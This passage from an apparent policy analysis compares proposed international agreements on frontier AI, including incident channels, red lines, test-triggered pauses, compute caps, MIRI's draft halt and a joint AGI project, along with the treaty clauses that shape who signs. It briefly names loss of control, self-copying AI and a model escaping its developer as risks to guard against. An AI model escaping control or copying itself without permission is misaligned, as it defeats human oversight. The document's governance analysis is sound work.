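The leaked minimum helped the side that read it, as expected from the theory. But Hughes could also see from Tokyo's instructions that Japan would accept 60% in return for a freeze on bases, which he happened to be able to grant without giving up much. If Japan's third choice had been only a figure of 60%, it might have left Washington with little more than that. A government worried about spies may therefore do better with a fallback that includes something it wants in return than with one that only lowers a number.

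Publishing a maximum demand seems to do little harm compared with revealing a fallback. The zero option delayed a treaty, as at least some of the people who devised it intended, but it also gave both governments a simple outcome to return to when circumstances changed. The TTIP mandate was also a public target, though a much less specific one, and there is no good evidence that it helped or hurt the EU's bargaining.

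The test ban and climate cases both involved published tiers, but the other side faced different choices. The weaker test ban was a treaty Moscow could sign, and it gave Moscow what it most wanted by not requiring inspectors. Once Moscow had a reason to want a treaty, it didn't need to accept the stronger one. The EU would make its lower-tier cut of 20% whatever others did, so they only had to decide whether a further 10 percentage points was worth what the EU asked in return, and for most of them it clearly wasn't. A state that wanted its higher tier to attract others would have to include more of what they value in that tier and less in the lower one.

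These negotiations are a biased sample because they are famous. Historians know about Yardley's telegrams because he wrote a bestseller, and a leak that changed nothing would probably have gone unrecorded. None of the five governments published the worst deal it would accept as its main negotiating strategy. The nearest examples are the Japanese navy's demand for 70% in 1930 and France's exclusion of film and television in 2013. France got everything it asked for because it had a veto and its partners lost little by agreeing. The other powers had more to lose by accepting the Japanese navy's demand, and Japan's government had to choose between breaking up the conference and defying its own admirals.

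## What terms have been proposed for a frontier AI agreement, from the weakest to the strongest?

Proposed terms for a frontier AI agreement range from a duty to report accidents to a worldwide halt on developing more capable systems. Researchers and campaigners wrote most of the detailed texts, so they show what a state could ask for, not necessarily what any state wants.

Four of the stronger proposals come with a draft treaty or a fairly detailed plan. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which bad test results trigger a pause. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would limit the computation that developers may use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt. It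 was drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to end in catastrophe. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how several countries could build the most advanced AI together.

The table puts the proposals in rough order of how much a leading state would give up.

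| Step | Main duty | Who takes on the duty | Risk it addresses | Cost to a leading state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Warn other governments about serious AI accidents | Governments, and companies through national law | An accident that spreads or looks like an attack | Embarrassment and a little information |
| Shared testing and reporting | Test advanced models, share results and give notice of large training runs | Developers and national testing bodies | Dangerous abilities that nobody has noticed | Some secrets and some delay |
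| Agreed red lines | Never build or use AI in certain ways | All parties | The worst misuse, and loss of control | Anything from almost nothing to a great deal |
| Conditional pause | Stop work on a model that testers find too risky | Developers above a compute threshold | Misuse, malfunction and loss of control | Little if its models pass, possibly its lead if they fail |
| Compute cap | Train and use no system above $10^{24}$ FLOPs | All parties, civilian and military | AI that nobody can control | Its best current models |
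| Halt to work towards superintelligence | Keep to a cap, gather chips in monitored sites and restrict research | All parties, with pressure on everyone else | Human extinction | Further progress, its lead and much of its secrecy |
| Joint project | Train frontier models only inside one shared project | Members, and non-members that want its benefits | A race, or domination by one country | Sole control |

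The joint project is an alternative to a halt rather than a stricter version of one, because it would build the systems that a halt forbids.

### Reporting and shared testing

The United States and China already have a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither has said which incidents it covers. Scholefield and colleagues would start inside each country, by requiring companies to report harm caused by AI and giving citizens a way to report it too. Part of their reason is that a record of incidents could build political support for stronger rules, since people may act only once they see concrete harm.

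Allies have also begun testing models together. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, jointly examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Rivals would find this harder, because the most revealing tests require access to a model's inner workings, and an institute may get that access only for models developed in its own country. China would then have to rely on an American report about an American model, and vice versa. The British institute has also warned that tests can't yet certify that a system is safe.

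Scher and colleagues describe a more demanding version as an early stage towards a halt. Each year, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other what their most consequential systems can do, what hardware they run on and where the data centres are. They would also give notice of major training runs. Neither would hand over its algorithms or its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. But a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets in a war, so this step could be riskier for a leading state than it first appears.

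### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that governments agree never to allow. In September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly, asking governments to agree on such limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former heads of state and ministers.

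The organisers gave examples of red lines in a Q&A accompanying the call, but named none in the call itself. The examples included letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, letting it pose as a human, and deploying systems that copy themselves without permission.

Critics who shared many of the organisers' worries thought this left the call with almost no content. They argued that a red line needs a clear trigger and a drastic response, and that most of the examples had neither. AI systems already pose as people and help with surveillance, so nobody could easily say whether the world had crossed those lines. A ban on AI that threatens jobs would fit the same loose definition, though many signatories would presumably oppose it. The critics also expected trouble when signatories discovered they had endorsed different things.

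The organisers replied that naming a specific line would probably have made the call fail. They weren't sure of the right wording and thought some versions would do more harm than good. In 2019, for example, OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, a model far weaker than a modern chatbot, and a ban on anything much stronger would in hindsight have been a mistake. The organisers preferred to let negotiators choose the limits and a technical body update them. They added that even an arbitrary limit can be useful, as in aviation, where regulators set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure.

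The call's vagueness probably attracted signatories, just as the autonomous weapons campaign had more supporters before it asked for specific commitments. But vagueness is less suitable for a negotiation, because a government could satisfy the call with a line that doesn't restrict anything it plans to do. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework offers a more useful example. One of its thresholds was AI that could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. The company said it would halt development at that point until it had adequate safeguards. This threshold specifies what to measure, though people could still argue about the measurement.

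By late November 2026, governments had not reached the kind of agreement proposed in the call. The Shenzhen understanding, the extended autonomous weapons talks and the September declaration on oversight all fall short. Naming the red lines would probably not have helped governments meet the deadline, because the Trump administration opposes "globalist regulation" in general, not just particular wordings.

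### A pause triggered by test results

Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, developers of models above a compute threshold would let public bodies test them during development and would undergo audits of their own security and risk management. If the testers judged a model's risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make it pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and it would need both the United States and China to join.

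A conditional pause may appeal to governments that disagree about the danger. Suppose state A would lose 40 points from an outright pause and state B would gain 30. They have no deal, because B's gain is too small to make up A's loss. Now suppose the pause happens only if A's models fail their tests. A puts the chance of that at 10%, so it expects to lose 4 points. B puts it at 60%, so it expects to gain 18. If B gives A a concession worth 10 points to each of them, both expect to come out ahead. At least one of them is wrong about the odds, but they don't have to settle that before signing the treaty.

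The arrangement works only if both sides trust the test. But A's own institute would probably test A's models, and it would be under enormous pressure to pass them.

The treaty's strictness also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe two views. Luca Righetti, who studies dangerous-capability tests, observes that a model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. He wants tests that would convince a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts with the relevant laboratory work. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues lean towards the second view, since their proposal requires testers to be convinced that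 the risk is acceptable. If nobody can yet produce such evidence for the most advanced models, their conditional pause would amount to a halt.

They would let the testing institutes set the compute threshold. The international proposals they review set thresholds between $10^{21}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOPs, while the EU's AI Act uses $10^{25}$ and a reporting rule from the Biden administration used $10^{26}$. Most of the proposals therefore set much lower thresholds than governments have used in their own rules.

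### A cap on training compute

Miotti's treaty would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems above $10^{24}$ FLOPs. Developers of systems between $10^{21}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOPs would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, however little computation it takes. Governments would report where their large concentrations of chips are, practise stopping a dangerous training run, set up a hotline between leaders and meet at least once a year to review the limits. They would later negotiate the creation of an international agency, which could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that the agency itself could build such systems safely.

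The ban on use makes this cap more disruptive every year, as more models exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above $10^{24}$ FLOPs by mid-2025. Under Miotti's wording, governments would have to withdraw all of them, including models behind popular chatbots. MIRI's draft sets the same limit for new training but lets people keep running existing models. A government that fell back from MIRI's halt to Miotti's cap would therefore accept a stricter rule on existing models.

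### MIRI's draft halt

MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement bars its parties from developing superintelligence or letting anyone under their jurisdiction develop it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit computation and hardware instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above $10^{24}$ FLOPs | Prohibited |
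| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above $10^{23}$ FLOPs | Prohibited |
| Training below those two limits | Above $10^{22}$ FLOPs | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any smaller training run | Up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs | Unrestricted |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the power of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

A technical body set up by the agreement could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

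These limits are far below the compute that developers already use. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, at $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, three times the limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had passed $10^{25}$ FLOPs by 2025. The research group Epoch AI put Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at roughly $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, or 500 times the limit.

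Developers publish few figures for their newest models, but hardware gives some idea of the scale. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to perform $10^{24}$ operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours, and could perform nearly 800 times as many operations in three months.

Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs. They also expect better algorithms to produce more capable models from the same amount of computation.

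#### Chips

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would have to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it into a declared facility and give the technical body a register. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover well-funded university laboratories but very few households. Owners could keep their chips, but those with smaller clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would check continuously for banned training, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

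Scher and colleagues are unsure how easy it would be to find a site with 1,000 H100 chips, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The 16-chip limit would therefore depend mostly on each government searching its own territory honestly.

The draft gives the United States and China unusual power. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored training run in writing, so either country could block a medium-sized AI project in any member state. The two would also start as the only members of the governing council, which acts by consensus. Another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. That version's council would have 15 members and decide most questions by majority vote. The two-member council would presumably be easier for the United States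 and China to accept but harder for other countries.

#### Research

A limit on computation becomes less effective if researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ FLOPs today would take less than $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, so anyone could train it without the inspectors' permission.

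The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across many separate sites, and on faster AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prevent. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to catch violations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

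Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and defend it only as necessary. In practice, it would be hard to separate restricted research from permitted research, because a better way to train a model that designs drugs may also be a better way to train other models.

#### States outside the agreement

A halt among a few countries would achieve little if others could overtake them. MIRI proposes that the parties refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties, and suggests banning imports of non-parties' AI services. The parties would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist prohibited research anywhere. If a country still seemed to be heading for superintelligence, the parties could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and, as a last resort, to a targeted military attack. Countries that joined would get access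 to supervised computing power, and poorer members would also get technical help.

The parties would thus worsen a holdout's no-agreement alternative while giving it a reason to join. This would probably work on a country that depends on imported chips, but it is less likely to work on one that already has a large stock. An attack on a state that never signed could also start the kind of war the draft is meant to prevent. MIRI also acknowledges that monitoring non-parties would cost the most at the beginning, when few states share the expense, and that this might deter smaller states from joining.

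#### Stages

Scher and colleagues describe a path to the agreement in six stages. First, the United States and China begin tracking chips and make a joint declaration that includes a promise not to start AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they open secure channels and exchange annual disclosures. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and in the fourth, the full agreement takes effect. The last two stages are for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it safely.

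The two governments now have a dialogue, an incident channel and an unwritten understanding on military AI, which make up a small part of the first two stages. The plan is less helpful about what should come next, because it goes from disclosures and trial inspections to the complete halt without a looser cap that the two countries could sign in between.

### A joint project instead

The Forethought note on artificial general intelligence (AGI) uses Intelsat as its model. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, and a country's votes in it depended on its investment. The note defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It says that it is work in progress and that many of its details are likely to be wrong.

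The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five others. Each founder could also shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

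China isn't among the founders, because the author presumes the United States would refuse to include it, but the project would encourage it to join. A country that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would still get cheap access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products and a share of the equity. A country that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

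The United States would give up much less in a joint project than in a halt. It would keep majority control and gain other countries' money, researchers and chip supplies. But the project is meant to address different dangers than a halt is, mainly a race between developers and one country dominating the world. Forethought's plan involves training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. These would speed up AI development, but they would also give the project a big enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

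A government that doubts anyone can yet build superintelligence safely could hardly accept this as a fallback. Both plans do, however, involve controlling chips and banning frontier training elsewhere. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, which Scholefield and colleagues review, combines the two plans. It would allow only a joint laboratory to train models above $10^{23}$ FLOPs, and nobody could go beyond $2.5 \times 10^{25}$.

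### Which proposers say what they would settle for

None of these four proposals includes a ranked list of acceptable deals. Forethought comes closest to stating a minimum. According to its note, most of the benefit comes from giving one project a monopoly on AGI and preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship, and the aim should be the most politically feasible plan that does both. That leaves the founders, voting shares and much else open to negotiation.

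Scholefield and colleagues list measures that governments could adopt sooner, including security audits, incident reporting and a requirement that cloud companies check their customers' identities. They present these as groundwork for the treaty, not a substitute. Miotti's text has no weaker version, though it leaves the international agency for later.

MIRI's position is less clear. Scher and colleagues call their six stages a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, but elsewhere MIRI refers to its "recommended rollout phases". The annotations on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mention that governments might prefer smaller first steps that keep the option of a halt open, but advise against this, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. MIRI's researchers are nevertheless preparing proposals for governments that choose the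 smaller steps.

MIRI's draft has clauses that make the agreement stricter if verification fails. If inspectors can't monitor a chip factory, for example, the factory has to stop making AI chips. These clauses protect the halt, but they don't help a government that can't get its rivals to sign.

The 2025 research agenda from the organisers of the Global Call lists fallback strategies as an open question, along with whether to seek a UN resolution, a G7 agreement or a deal among willing states.

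Campaigners can have good reason not to name a fallback, because opponents could quote a group that admitted it would settle for incident reporting, just as they can now quote Singapore's foreign minister on why a halt is unrealistic. But campaigners have no vote to trade, so they can't win concessions by staying silent. Their silence may also leave a sympathetic government without a good second-best text when negotiators reject the first.

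### Do weak agreements lead to strong ones?

Supporters of modest first steps think that trust and institutions grow with use. Scher and colleagues note that arms control has usually developed in stages. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, and in 1991 they agreed to phase out thousands of nuclear warheads each. Early AI measures are available now, unlike a halt, and could similarly give governments practice at sharing information and a supply of trained inspectors.

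The main objection is that governments may not have 19 years to deal with AI. Suppose they negotiate three increasingly strict agreements and each takes 18 months. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 140 over those four and a half years, and many more chips would be in circulation by then. Scher and colleagues add that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train next, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

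A weak agreement can also use up the political pressure for a strong one, as the partial test ban of 1963 probably did. But a strong one can still follow. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in harmful chemicals, and governments agreed on cuts just two years later.

These cases suggest judging a first step by how much it helps later agreements. A register of chips and research on verification would both help, because a cap or a halt would need them anyway. A declaration that nobody can check would help much less, and leaders could still say that they had dealt with the problem. The US-China incident channel could help later agreements or become a similar excuse, depending on how serious an incident has to be before the two governments use it.

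### Terms prepared for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that ordinary diplomacy will get far. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, they argue that the United States and China gain too much from competing, and that governments may accept binding rules only when the consequences of inaction become too serious. A crisis could bring this about, such as a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over an AI system. They therefore want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties in advance, with agreed red lines, and to give AI safety institutes formal powers to respond.

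MIRI thinks a near miss or a surge of public concern could suddenly make its proposal possible. Forethought gives a similar reason for working out a joint project before anyone wants one.

A crisis would make having no deal look worse to each government, which would widen the range of terms they would accept, perhaps only for a few months. Negotiators with a finished text could spend that time bargaining instead of drafting. They might also have an advantage because the first serious draft can be hard to replace.

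Chernobyl, one of Wilkinson and colleagues' examples, supports part of this argument. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted conventions on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and on helping one another afterwards. The drafters could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written. But the terms were fairly weak, and a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants themselves took until 1994.

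The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much milder shock. Two months later, the United States and China announced their incident channel, the weakest step in the table. The break-in may have helped bring about the channel, but the two countries' leaders had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI.

Crises can also make agreement less likely. If one country blamed a cyberattack on another's AI, both might race harder to develop AI. MIRI most fears a loss of control that leaves nobody able to negotiate, which would make a treaty drafted in advance useless. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves find that responses work best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist, which is also a good reason to start with modest measures.

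In a crisis, the right terms would depend on what had gone wrong. A market crash caused by trading software might lead to shared testing and faster incident reports, but would do little to persuade anyone to cap training runs. The discovery of a secret data centre would strengthen the case for a chip register and inspections. A model that escaped its developer's control might make a conditional pause or a cap acceptable for the first time. A government preparing for a crisis would need a draft agreement for each of these cases, and some idea of which drafts it would still sign after the crisis had passed.

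## Which treaty clauses let states with different minimums sign the same agreement?

Drafters can win over a reluctant state by requiring less of it, by making it worse off outside the treaty, or by letting it leave later if the deal goes badly. All of these can bring in more signatures, but the treaty usually achieves less as a result.

### Depth against participation

A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom used this idea in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) to explain why states keep most of their treaties. Many treaties require little that governments weren't already planning to do, so high compliance may only mean that the treaties are shallow.

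Scott Barrett's 1994 paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* explains why a deep treaty may attract few members. A simplified version of his model has ten identical states. Cutting pollution costs a state 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 4. Two states acting together would each get 8 at a cost of 10, so they wouldn't make the cuts. Three would each get 12, a net gain of 2. A fourth state gets the same 12 at no cost by staying out, but only 16 − 10 = 6 by joining. The treaty therefore stops at three members, although each of the ten would gain 30 if everybody joined.

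Making cooperation more valuable doesn't solve this. If the benefit rises from 4 to 6, two states are enough to make the treaty worthwhile, and only two join. Similarly, in Barrett's fuller model, treaties can attract many members when they improve little on what states would do alone.

Limits on frontier AI resemble this model because they too would protect states that don't join. But the states aren't identical, so an agreement among the three with the most advanced developers might be enough, while one among a hundred others might achieve very little.

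In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan argued that the trade-off between how many states join a treaty and how much it requires of them depends on every state having to accept the same duty. If a treaty can set different levels for different states, a reluctant state can join without weakening the others' commitments.

#### Three states and two measures

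Suppose states A, B and C are discussing a common core and a compute cap. Under the core, members send each other confidential incident reports and records of chip sales. Each member loses 4 by doing this and gains 8 for every other member. The cap comes with inspections. Each state gains 15 for every other state that accepts the cap, even if it doesn't accept the cap itself. A and B each lose 10 by accepting, but C, which leads in AI, loses 50. With no deal, A has 20, B has 30 and C has 60, so these are their minimums.

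| State | No deal | One treaty with both measures, all three join | Same treaty, only A and B join | Core for all three, cap as an optional protocol for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 52 | 29 | 37 |
| B | 30 | 62 | 39 | 47 |
| C | 60 | 52 | 90 | 102 |

C would refuse the uniform treaty, because 52 is less than 60. A and B would still sign it with each other. If the drafters move the cap into an optional protocol, C joins the core treaty to get the reports, and all three do better than under the two-member treaty.

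The protocol should take effect only if both A and B accept it. If B kept its cap whatever A did, A could skip the protocol and have 47 instead of 37. If B's cap depends on A's, skipping the protocol leaves A with only 32.

C does best out of this arrangement and has no reason to accept the cap. With these numbers that is tolerable, since C would lose 50 by accepting it and the other two would gain only 30 between them. But the leading state's restraint may well be worth more than anyone else's. If it were worth 30 to each of the others, all three could gain if C accepted the cap and A and B gave it something worth more than 50 in return. An optional protocol would bring C into the agreement but miss this better deal.

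### Letting states accept different duties

#### Binding and non-binding terms

A government may accept a political promise but reject the same commitment as law, especially if the legal version needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. The 2015 Paris Agreement combines legal and political commitments. Each party has a legal duty to submit a national climate pledge every five years, but no legal duty to achieve it. Shortly before the conference adopted the text, American officials noticed a sentence under which developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emissions targets. The organisers changed the word to "should", which allowed the United States to join without a Senate vote.

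An AI agreement could similarly oblige each government to publish how it tests frontier models but let it choose the tests. States may then promise only what they already planned to do, and they may neglect even the binding part. New climate pledges were due in February 2025, and according to Finke, only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one by September.

#### A framework convention with protocols

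A framework convention puts the harder duties in separate protocols, which each state can accept or refuse. The most detailed version for AI comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a convention to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and make legitimate decisions about its future. It sketches nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to military use. To speed up agreement, it suggests that the convention might create little more than a regular conference of its members, with other institutions following later.

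Their first priority is a protocol on public safety, which would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- Systems with a negligible global risk would need no international rules.
- Systems with a manageable risk would need a licence that met common standards.
- Only an international joint laboratory could build and run systems with a higher but tolerable risk.
- Nobody could build systems with an unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed.

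Like a conditional pause, these tiers could suit governments that disagree about the danger, though they would then argue over how to classify a new model. Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that methods for assessing these risks are at an early stage, and suggest acting on the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range. Before signing, a government with leading developers would presumably want to know who decides what range is reasonable.

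The delay between a convention and a binding protocol is another problem. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets, adopted in Kyoto in 1997, didn't take effect until 2005. Even the two years between the ozone convention and its protocol would be a long time in AI. A state with a high minimum can also join the convention and take part in its meetings without ever accepting a protocol.

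#### Optional protocols and reservations

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states are discussing autonomous weapons, requires each state to accept at least two of its protocols when it joins. An AI convention could offer protocols on incident reporting, chip registers, inspections and training limits, and require every member to choose two. That would stop states from joining without taking on any obligations, though most would choose the two protocols that are easiest to meet. Drafters could avoid this by making one of the demanding protocols compulsory for any state with large data centres.

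Reservations let a state make its own exceptions to a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can generally make a reservation unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that, in a random sample of treaties, states had attached reservations to 32% of the human rights agreements by the time those agreements took effect, but to only 1% of the economic ones.

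The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, shows how reservations can change a rule for everybody. Many states, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, joined but reserved the right to use such weapons against an enemy that used them first. In practice, the ban became a promise not to use them first, and governments continued to stockpile poison gas. A state that made a similar reservation to an AI treaty ("we will observe the cap unless another state exceeds it") would have to keep chips and engineers ready in case it needed to use the exception, and other states could hardly tell those preparations from cheating. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allows no reservations.

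#### Different duties for different groups

Drafters can set different obligations for different states in the main text, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does for private companies. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990 the parties also set up a fund to help pay for those countries' cuts.

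In an AI agreement, states with frontier developers could accept a cap and inspections, while states that only host data centres could keep a register of chips. States with neither could promise not to help anyone evade the rules, in return for access to supervised computing power.

A fixed list of which countries belong to each group soon goes out of date. The Kyoto Protocol set targets only for countries on a list of industrialised states drawn up in 1992. China wasn't on the list and became the world's largest emitter within about 15 years. In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the protocol, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound the United States without new commitments from developing countries. In AI, a country could move between groups in a year or two by building data centres. A test based on installed computing power would update the groups automatically,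 but it would give governments a reason to hide chips or rent them abroad.

### Deciding who has to join

#### Entry into force

A treaty usually takes effect once a certain number of states have ratified it. Drafters can use this condition to reassure a state that it won't be bound while its rivals are not. The Montreal Protocol required 11 ratifications by states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after governments adopted it.

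The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 states with nuclear power or research reactors, and it can't enter into force until all of them ratify it. During the talks, India objected to being on the list, and it has never signed. The treaty also lacks ratifications from eight other listed states, including the United States, China, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force.

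The three-state example shows why drafters might still want to require a named state's signature, and why doing so is risky. If the uniform treaty can take effect only with C, C can no longer stay outside and benefit from the others' restraint. It must choose between 52 inside and 60 with no deal, so it refuses to sign, and A and B lose the treaty they could have had. But suppose the cap's burden on C were only 37, making the treaty worth 65 to it. C would then sign if its signature was necessary, but if A and B were going ahead anyway, it would stay outside and get 90. Naming a state therefore works when that state slightly prefers the treaty to no deal, but if the drafters misjudge its minimum, the other states can lose the treaty altogether.

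A treaty that takes effect once its members hold a set share of total capacity is usually easier to bring into force than one that needs every state on a list, because several combinations of states can reach the share. This may not be true in AI. If one country had 70% of the relevant computing power, any requirement above 30% would give it a veto. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar problem because its members had to include industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to join, only Russia could bring the total above 55%. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the EU agreed to support its membership of the World Trade Organization.

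A deadline could reduce the risk of deadlock. For the first two years, an AI treaty might take effect only if both the United States and China joined. After that, the other states could vote to start without whichever was missing. The missing state would know that its veto was temporary, though it might still wait to join.

#### Trade measures against non-parties

Under the Montreal Protocol, members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members and later restricted exports to them. Barrett credits these measures with much of the protocol's success in attracting nearly every country, because they reserved part of the benefit of cooperation for members. They also reassured members that production wouldn't move to states outside the treaty.

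AI chips are the obvious equivalent, and MIRI's draft halt would deny them to non-parties. In the three-state example, staying outside the uniform treaty is worth 90 points to C and joining is worth 52, so restrictions would have to reduce the value of staying out by more than 38 points for C to join. If the cap is an optional protocol, they would have to reduce the value of refusing it by more than 50 points for C to accept it.

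A threat of this size is credible only if the members would lose little by carrying it out. If A and B sold most of their chips to C, their own companies would lobby against the ban. A ban that begins when only two small states have joined would also hurt the members more than the outsider, so drafters might delay it until the treaty covered most of the chip supply. Smuggling could also weaken the ban, since the chemicals ban led to a large black market in the 1990s, and chips are easier to hide than refrigerator gas and worth far more per kilogram.

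#### A small founding group

A few like-minded states can write a strict treaty and admit others later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that this can produce deeper cooperation than starting with everyone, because reluctant states can't weaken the first draft. Those states decide later whether membership is worth accepting the existing rules.

The European Union began with a core group of six countries and admitted others later. Britain declined to join the founders in the 1950s, and when it entered in 1973 it had to accept a farm policy that suited it badly. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would also let a core group adopt their safety protocol first, but they want it to apply to every country eventually.

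Starting with a small founding group works if latecomers need what the group has. In AI, a founding group of American allies could offer chips and advanced models, but China might prefer to lead its own group. Merging two groups with different rules might be harder than negotiating among 20 states from the start. A founding group is more promising if it includes both the United States and China, though most of the difficult bargaining then takes place before the group exists.

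### How an easy exit changes the minimum

A right to leave makes it safer to join. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that a treaty will suit it and be worth 70. There is a 40% chance that it will turn out badly, perhaps because a non-member catches up, and be worth only 10. No deal is worth 50. If A can't leave, the treaty is worth

$$0.6\times70+0.4\times10=46$$

on average, so A refuses. If A can leave and return to 50 when things go badly, the treaty is worth

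$$0.6\times70+0.4\times50=62$$

and A signs. Without an exit, A would insist on a treaty worth at least 77 in the good case. With one, anything above 50 is enough.

An exit clause that lets A leave is a risk for B. Suppose B also gets 70 while A stays and 50 with no deal, but ends up with 30 if A leaves suddenly, because B has slowed its own developers. B should then sign only if the chance of A leaving is 50% or less. If A has to give enough notice for B to recover some lost ground and end up with 45, B can accept a chance of up to 80%. A long notice period can therefore make the treaty more attractive to states that fear being left behind, though it can also deter a state that might want to leave quickly.

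States that expect others to leave have reason to agree to less initially. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents a model in which the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, but never so far that no state would ever want to leave.

#### What treaties usually say

Most treaties allow exit. In Koremenos's sample, the typical agreement has both a fixed term and a withdrawal clause. If a treaty has no provision for withdrawal, the default under the Vienna Convention is that a state can't leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. If either exception applies, the state must give at least 12 months' notice. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer 2010) explains that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. A state also generally can't leave only part of a treaty, so one that disliked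 inspections would have to abandon the compute cap too, unless the drafters had put the two in separate protocols.

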